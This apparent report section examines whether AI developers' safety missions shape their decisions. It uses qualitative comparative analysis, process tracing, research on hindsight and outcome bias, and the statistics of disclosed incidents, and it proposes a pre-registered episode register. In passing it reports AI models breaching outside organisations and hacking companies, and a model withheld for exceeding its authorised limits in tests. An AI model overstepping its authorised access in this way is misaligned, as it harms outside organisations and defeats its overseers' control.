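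The complex solution makes no assumptions about the empty combinations, so it describes only the firms that reached a C. The intermediate solution uses what Ragin calls easy counterfactuals, which are empty combinations whose outcome we can probably predict from existing knowledge. Here it needs only the assumption that Anthropic would still reach a C if it also had a rich parent company. Under this solution, an American-owned firm whose founder had warned about AI reached a C if it also had either a mission or another large business.

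In the parsimonious solution, a mission is enough by itself. To reach that solution, we have to guess the outcomes for eight of the ten empty combinations. One of these guesses, which nothing in the table supports, is that a Chinese developer with a safety mission, no other large business and no record of warnings would have got a C.

The solution is also sensitive to how we code the cases. If Google DeepMind had scored 0.02 lower, it would have missed a C, and the parsimonious solution would have been a mission alone. We'd get the same solution if we kept its score and counted it as a mission firm. If we count xAI as a mission firm instead, the table contains a contradiction. If we lower the cut-off to D+, Meta counts as successful, and American ownership replaces the founders' warnings in the parsimonious solution.

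### Patterns in shuffled outcomes

We added the founders' warnings only because the first three conditions failed to separate Google DeepMind from Meta. How easily would adding a condition fix this kind of failure if the grades had nothing to do with the conditions?

There are 84 ways to choose which three of the nine firms reach a C. For each choice, we can check whether any two firms with identical codes get different outcomes. If none do, QCA will find a solution that fits perfectly. The table shows what happens as we keep adding plausible conditions:

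| Conditions | Distinct combinations among the firms | Random choices that fit perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| The first three | 5 | 5 of 84 (6%) |
| Add: founder warned | 6 | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Add: answered the index survey | 7 | 20 of 84 (24%) |
| Add: Chinese-owned | 8 | 42 of 84 (50%) |
| Add: began as a non-profit | 9 | 84 of 84 (100%) |

With seven conditions, every firm has its own combination, so no two firms can have the same conditions but different grades, and QCA can "explain" any set of grades. Even the four-condition table would fit about one in nine random sets of grades. The real chance of a fit is higher, because we chose the fourth condition after seeing the grades and could have tried others until one worked. Many applications of QCA also accept imperfect fits, which makes chance patterns even easier to find.

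Ragin's account of the method suggests a reply. He says that this kind of research refines vague theories rather than formally testing them, so a perfect fit isn't meant as a significance test. Researchers are supposed to know each case well enough to judge whether a combination makes sense. He also points out that statistical methods rely on assumptions about missing combinations too, and that their users rarely examine them. The regression on all nine firms, for example, relied on the assumption that a mission would add as many grade points in China as in the United States. With QCA, we at least have to write such assumptions down.

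This is a reasonable defence of QCA as a way to organise what we know, but it also means that we can't tell from the table whether its pattern is real. The intermediate solution suggests that a rich parent company can substitute for a mission, but Google DeepMind is the only case that supports this. To check it, we'd have to study how Google DeepMind and Meta work internally and find out why Google DeepMind did better.

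### Evidence from inside a decision

Researchers use process tracing to answer a narrower question, which Mahoney (2012) puts as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?" They sort the evidence into four kinds of test, based on what they would learn from finding it or not finding it. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, while passing a smoking gun test is enough to confirm it. Passing a doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient for accepting the hypothesis, and passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither.

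Take the claim that its safety mission caused Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's demand. The main rival explanations are that Anthropic wanted to protect its reputation with customers and recruits, or that its leaders would have objected to these uses at any company. The examples in this table are hypothetical:

| Test | If we find the evidence | If we don't | Example | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
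| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The chief executive publicly explains the refusal as a matter of safety | Usually |
| Hoop | Still possible | Very unlikely | Records show that those who decided had raised these risks before refusing | Partly, in dated policies and interviews |
| Smoking gun | Very likely | Little change | A private message says that refusing will cost money and win no goodwill, but that the mission requires it | Only after a leak or lawsuit |
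| Doubly decisive | Almost certain | Almost ruled out | Full minutes show directors ready to sign until someone argued that the contract conflicted with the mission | Almost never |

In Bayesian terms, a hoop test has a large likelihood ratio when the evidence is missing, and a smoking-gun test has one when the evidence is found. The minutes can be doubly decisive, giving strong evidence in either case, only if they are complete and candid. If they recorded the whole discussion and nobody mentioned the mission, the claim would be close to refuted. A two-line summary that gave no reasons would prove very little either way.

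These categories are matters of degree. Anthropic's founders have talked about dangerous AI for years, so the company would probably pass the hoop test even if it had refused only to protect its reputation. A harder test would be whether its leaders had objected to these particular uses before they knew how customers would react.

A smoking gun also has to rule out the right alternative explanation. A message such as "we can't do this, it's wrong" would count against the reputation explanation, but it wouldn't distinguish the effect of the mission from that of the leaders' personal ethics, which they might have brought to any company they ran. To distinguish those, we'd want evidence that the mission itself limited their options, such as a lawyer's advice about the company's charter or a warning that staff who had joined because of the mission would leave.

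Public evidence is mostly of the weaker kinds. Firms publish their policies and their leaders give interviews, but internal messages and minutes stay private. Lawsuits are an exception, and the Musk trial produced sworn testimony about OpenAI that no scorecard could have obtained. But lawsuits produce records of disputes, so they tend to show conflict over a mission rather than decisions where everyone agreed to be careful. Access also varies between firms. The Future of Life Institute says Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which makes it harder to learn from former employees why Meta made a decision.

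Even a complete account of the refusal would cover only that decision. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications and gradually reversed course. When pressed about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. The mission could have caused the refusal and still had little influence on the rest of Anthropic's military work.

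To learn how much a cause matters in general, researchers need conditional probabilities. Sekhon notes that process tracing doesn't directly provide these unless researchers compare many instances of the process. Medicine shows that people can learn whether a treatment works and how it works at different times. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before John Vane discovered how it works in 1971. In 1948, a general practitioner noticed that none of the 400 men to whom he had prescribed aspirin had had a heart attack, but it took a large randomised experiment before American regulators approved aspirin in 1985 for preventing heart attacks.

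Nobody can randomise missions, but researchers could trace how a mission affected a class of decisions instead of just one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they examined ten disputed contracts and releases at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the mission led to a safer choice in three cases, led to a riskier one in one, and made no difference in six. That would be a much better guide to the mission's effect than any single episode, though it would still cover only two firms. The researchers would have to choose the ten decisions before knowing how they turned out. Otherwise a critic could pick only retreats and a supporter only refusals, and they would reach opposite conclusions even if both traced every decision correctly.

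## Why do stories about these firms mislead, and what guards against it?

People can misjudge even fairly chosen episodes, because they already know how each one ended and usually have an opinion of the firm.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome had been. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading which outcome had "really" happened, but each group read a different one, so three of them had false information.

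Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who believed the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, students who had read a reported outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning what really happened can't explain this, because most of the groups had read a false outcome.

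The reported outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. Those who read that the British won gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats than those who read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, the staff letter supporting Sam Altman now looks like the obvious deciding factor in the OpenAI board crisis, although the directors presumably didn't expect it.

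Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the difference was still 9.2 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations in this same "ignore what you know" task. The bias is probably real, but its size is less certain than it seemed from the original study.

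Hindsight can distort the Bayesian calculations, which depend on how likely an event seemed beforehand. Fischhoff calculated that reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in January 2026 a careful reader would have given Anthropic a 30% chance of dropping its pause commitment if missions work, and a 50% chance if they make no difference. If the reader starts with even odds that missions work, the event should lower that probability to $0.3/(0.3+0.5) = 0.38$. If hindsight doubles the odds behind both figures, they become 46% and 67%, and the probability falls only to 0.41. But if the reader feels that only the cynical story was obvious all along, hindsight raises only the 50% figure, to 67%, and the probability falls to 0.31.

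### Sound decisions with bad results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when we know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

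The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. Most students didn't change their answers by much, and in 46% of comparisons they gave both versions the same rating. But when the ratings differed, the successful version was rated higher almost five times as often as the unsuccessful one. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people, following a plan they had registered in advance, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

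Altman's later return did not change what OpenAI's directors knew when they dismissed him on 17 November 2023. If he had not returned, many people who now cite the dismissal as proof that missions are powerless would probably cite it as proof that missions work.

Baron and Hershey point out, however, that a bad result can tell us something about what the decision-maker knew, especially if decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. Outsiders see little of what happens inside a frontier developer, and the developer has good reason to present its choices favorably. So if a model causes serious harm after release, it is reasonable to suspect that the firm had warnings. This reasoning is much weaker where documents or testimony already show what the firm knew.

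### One firm standing for a category

In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group nothing about how typical she was. The story made readers' attitudes to welfare less favourable, and Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that it did so whether or not they thought she was typical.

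If that result carries over, adding "this is only one company" to the story of the superalignment team will do little to stop readers from generalising. Freling (2014) also describes many studies in which anecdotes outweigh more reliable statistics. A resignation letter from someone who led the team is much easier to remember than a gap of 1.54 grade points with a wide interval.

Professional training may not help much either. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl tested whether 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology faculty would notice when an experiment used too few examples of a category, such as one man to represent all men. All three groups tended to miss the problem unless the researchers made it rather obvious. Arguments about safety missions often have the same problem because Anthropic is their only example. With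 one company, it is easy to mistake the effects of its founders, investors and luck for the effects of its mission.

### Halos and lucky streaks

The halo effect occurs when a general impression of a firm influences judgements of its particular qualities. People describe a chief executive as bold when the company is making money, and as reckless for the same behaviour when profits fall. Phil Rosenzweig's *The Halo Effect* (2007) argued that this bias affects business bestsellers that pick successful companies and look for what they have in common. Much of the evidence in these bestsellers comes from people who already knew which companies had succeeded.

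In *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, published in Ivey Business Journal, Raynor, Ahmed and Henderson asked whether the companies in those books were exceptional. They sorted all companies on American exchanges into tenths by return on assets for each year from 1966 to 2006, then counted how often companies moved between tenths. A company in the top tenth had a 49% chance of staying there the next year. Using only these year-to-year probabilities, they simulated the history of each of more than 17,000 companies 1,000 times to see what records chance would produce.

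Eleven of these books and studies had called 228 companies great. The researchers could classify 150 of them, and 82 of those had records that the simulation rarely produced. But among thousands of companies, some will have rare records by luck. When the researchers also required the chance of such a false positive to be below 10%, only 30 companies passed, a fifth of the 150. None of the 30 came from *Good to Great*, one of the best-known books.

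Success isn't all luck. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, found more lasting high performers than chance would produce, though also enough lucky ones to fool many observers. A long run of success can also come from an early lead that makes later success easier. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that we have to allow for this cumulative advantage before crediting a firm's abilities. The same caution applies to Anthropic's repeated first places on the Future of Life index, because an early reputation for safety attracts safety researchers, and their work helps to earn the next good grade.

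A halo could also affect the grades directly, since the reviewers know which firm they are grading and choose how to weight the indicators. If they trust Anthropic, they may read a vague sentence in its policy as honest uncertainty and a similar sentence from xAI as evasion. We calculated earlier that a firm's grades in different domains have a correlation of about 0.66. We'd expect that if there were a halo, but also if some firms were more careful about everything, so we can't tell from the published grades how large the halo is.

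### Counting the incidents we hear about

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations. Google confirmed a comparable case after a press report. A simple count of incidents would treat the two firms the same, even though the public learned of the cases in different ways.

Let $N_i$ be the number of incidents at firm $i$, $p_i$ the share it publishes itself, and $q$ the share of the remainder that journalists, victims or regulators uncover. The number we hear about is then, on average,

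$$K_i = N_i\,\bigl[p_i + (1-p_i)\,q\bigr]$$

Suppose an open firm has 4 incidents and publishes 90% of them, while a secretive firm has 10 and publishes 10%. If outsiders uncover 20% of the rest at each firm, the public would learn of about 3.7 incidents at the open firm and 2.8 at the secretive one. The open firm would look worse even though it had less than half as many incidents.

Counting only the incidents that outsiders uncovered would bias the comparison against the secretive firm instead. The expected counts would be 1.8 for the secretive firm and 0.08 for the other, making the secretive firm look more than 20 times as bad when it had only 2.5 times as many incidents. Outsiders can't uncover what a firm has already announced, so this count mostly measures concealment.

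A firm also has to look for incidents before it can publish them. One that never checks its test logs may honestly report none. So even the firm is uncertain of $N_i$, and publishing everything it knows would not change that.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, serious incident reporting counts toward the information-sharing domain, while major incidents and the firm's response to them count toward the current-harms domain. Disclosing an incident can therefore help a firm in one domain and hurt it in the other. This seems fairer than a raw count of incidents, but the balance between the two domains depends on the individual reviewers.

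Klaus Fiedler argues in the psychology paper *Beware of samples!* that people are bad at correcting for how a sample was selected, even when the selection is systematic. A disclosure also doesn't prove that a company is virtuous, because it may have been prudent for any company. The organisations that Anthropic's models breached might have noticed and spoken up if Anthropic hadn't published first.

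### Episodes that point the other way

The three familiar episodes all look bad for missions. Other events in 2026 look better, though each has a sceptical reading.

Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects more from stands a firm takes now than from promises to take them later, credited Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic had already dropped its ban on military work, so the dispute was only about terms, or that the company was protecting its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised its "questionable military engagements" and asked for stronger safeguards.

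In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a finished model is expensive, and people say a mission should produce decisions like this. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and a legal risk, particularly for a firm whose models had hacked other companies two months earlier. Gray Swan's tracker already lists a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay may have been short.

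Anthropic and OpenAI also announced, within days of each other, that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. This is the weakest of the three. The Future of Life Institute notes that the pause would require several companies in several countries to stop together under verifiable terms, and that nobody promised to go first or defined what would trigger it. Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause, so the statements don't distinguish the two clearest mission firms from their closest rival.

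Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, would probably discount all of this. After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, he wrote that he had never had any faith in its policy. He asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things finally turn out, not by promises that have yet to be fulfilled or arguable signs of hope.

By his standard the endorsements of a pause count for nothing yet, which seems right for promises. But "finally" has no date, so a cynic can wait through any amount of good news and end the tally at the first failure. Nearly every firm will eventually fail if judged that way. If a firm has a 20% chance each year of weakening some pledge, the chance that it does so at least once in ten years is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

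Another participant asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance, having found only claims that such policies weren't enough, which is a different criticism. Someone else recalled him making several such predictions to Anthropic staff at a gathering in 2024, with 30 or more people in the room. The person who had asked agreed that those who were there should give him credit, but said that others couldn't check his wording, his confidence or his other predictions. Yudkowsky had himself explained the underlying problem in a post called *Hindsight bias*. Mikhail Samin has a stronger claim to have warned people, because he published a post calling Anthropic untrustworthy in November 2025, three months before the change.

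### What a single case can teach

Individual episodes are still worth studying alongside averages. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz made the classic defence of learning from very little history in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). Organisations often face important events that happen too rarely to analyse statistically. March and his colleagues recommend examining many aspects of each event and interpreting it from several points of view. They also suggest learning from things that nearly happened. A near-collision between aircraft, for example, reveals something about the risk of a crash without anyone dying.

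Investigators could treat GPT-6.1 Astra as a near miss and ask who noticed the problem, who wanted to release the model anyway, and what would have happened if the test had come a week later. They would learn more about OpenAI's controls from the answers than from a long list of uneventful releases. March and his colleagues also warn that near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, that is evidence both that flying is dangerous and that pilots can handle the danger.

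Rare decisions are most informative when the firm has to give something up. Suppose a firm would publish a reassuring statement about safety with probability 0.95 if its mission matters and 0.90 if it cares only about revenue, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Suppose also that it would give up a large contract with probability 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, a ratio of 4. About 26 independent statements would then provide as much evidence as that one decision. An analyst who counted each statement and each decision as one data point would lose most of this information.

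The ratio of 4 depends on the cost being real. If Anthropic gained as much from the publicity as it lost from the Pentagon, a firm that cared only about revenue would have refused too, and the ratio would be close to 1. Checking this requires the kind of detailed study of a single case that March and his colleagues defend. They distinguish reliable learning, where people come to share an interpretation, from valid learning, where the interpretation helps them understand and predict events. The story that OpenAI's investors and staff defeated its mission is widely shared, but that alone doesn't make it valid.

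### Keeping an episode register

A register would let us keep the detail of episodes without giving too much weight to the most famous ones. The people running it would write down which episodes count before the period starts. The rule might cover every occasion in 2027 when one of the nine firms on the Future of Life index delays or withdraws a model over safety, changes a published safety commitment, or accepts or refuses a contract with disputed safety terms, and every occasion when one of their models causes harm outside the firm. Vague words like "significant" would let people decide what counts after they know the outcome. The work on welfare stories, single examples and business bestsellers supports fixing the rule early, because in each case people drew conclusions from examples without allowing for how the examples were chosen.

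The team would then search equally hard for every firm. That could mean ten hours per firm each quarter, using the same kinds of source, with Chinese speakers for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai and a French speaker for Mistral. Each entry would record whether the firm, a victim, a journalist, a regulator or a court revealed the episode first. The calculation above is the main reason for this. Equal effort stops the searchers from adding their own bias, though it can't make a secretive firm as visible as an open one. The record of sources lets readers see how much of a firm's total comes from its own disclosures.

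Where possible, the people scoring an episode shouldn't know the firm or the result. One person would write a summary that stops at the moment of decision and leaves out names, and others would score it on a fixed scale. This step has the best experimental support, since Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside an outcome they knew when he asked them to. Participants in Baron and Hershey's research who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but then let outcomes affect their judgments. Anyone following the industry would recognise the dismissal of Sam Altman, so hiding names would work mainly for smaller episodes. Scorers could guess the firm afterwards, and the team could separately report the scores from people who guessed wrong.

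The support for the fixed scale is more indirect. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, report that, given the same evidence, statistical formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts, and usually more so. One formula predicted auction prices for mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters did. Its designers could check it against real prices, but nobody has a comparable measure of how safe a developer is. A fixed scale would make the scoring more consistent, but it might still measure the wrong thing.

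Forecasts should go on record before each decision, with a probability and a date. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Fischhoff reports that weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the rest. A written record prevents this and lets anyone check how a forecast fared. For example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and its estimate stood at about 0% after version 3.0 of the policy.

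The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose a cynic had given a 90% chance that Anthropic would drop the pause and a 90% chance that it would give in to the Pentagon. The first happened and the second didn't, so the scores would be 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. Someone who said 50% both times would have done better, with 0.25. Two forecasts prove very little, but a few dozen, covering firms with and without a mission, would show whether cynicism about missions helps predict what firms do.

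At the end of the period, the team would publish the results of every defensible analysis. The analyses might differ in whether they count Google DeepMind as a mission firm, whether they weight episodes by severity or equally, and whether they include incidents that firms disclosed themselves, which would give eight results. The team would publish all eight because relabelling a single firm can remove most of a gap, as with the index scores. It could name one analysis in advance as its main one, but readers would still see whether the other seven gave similar results.
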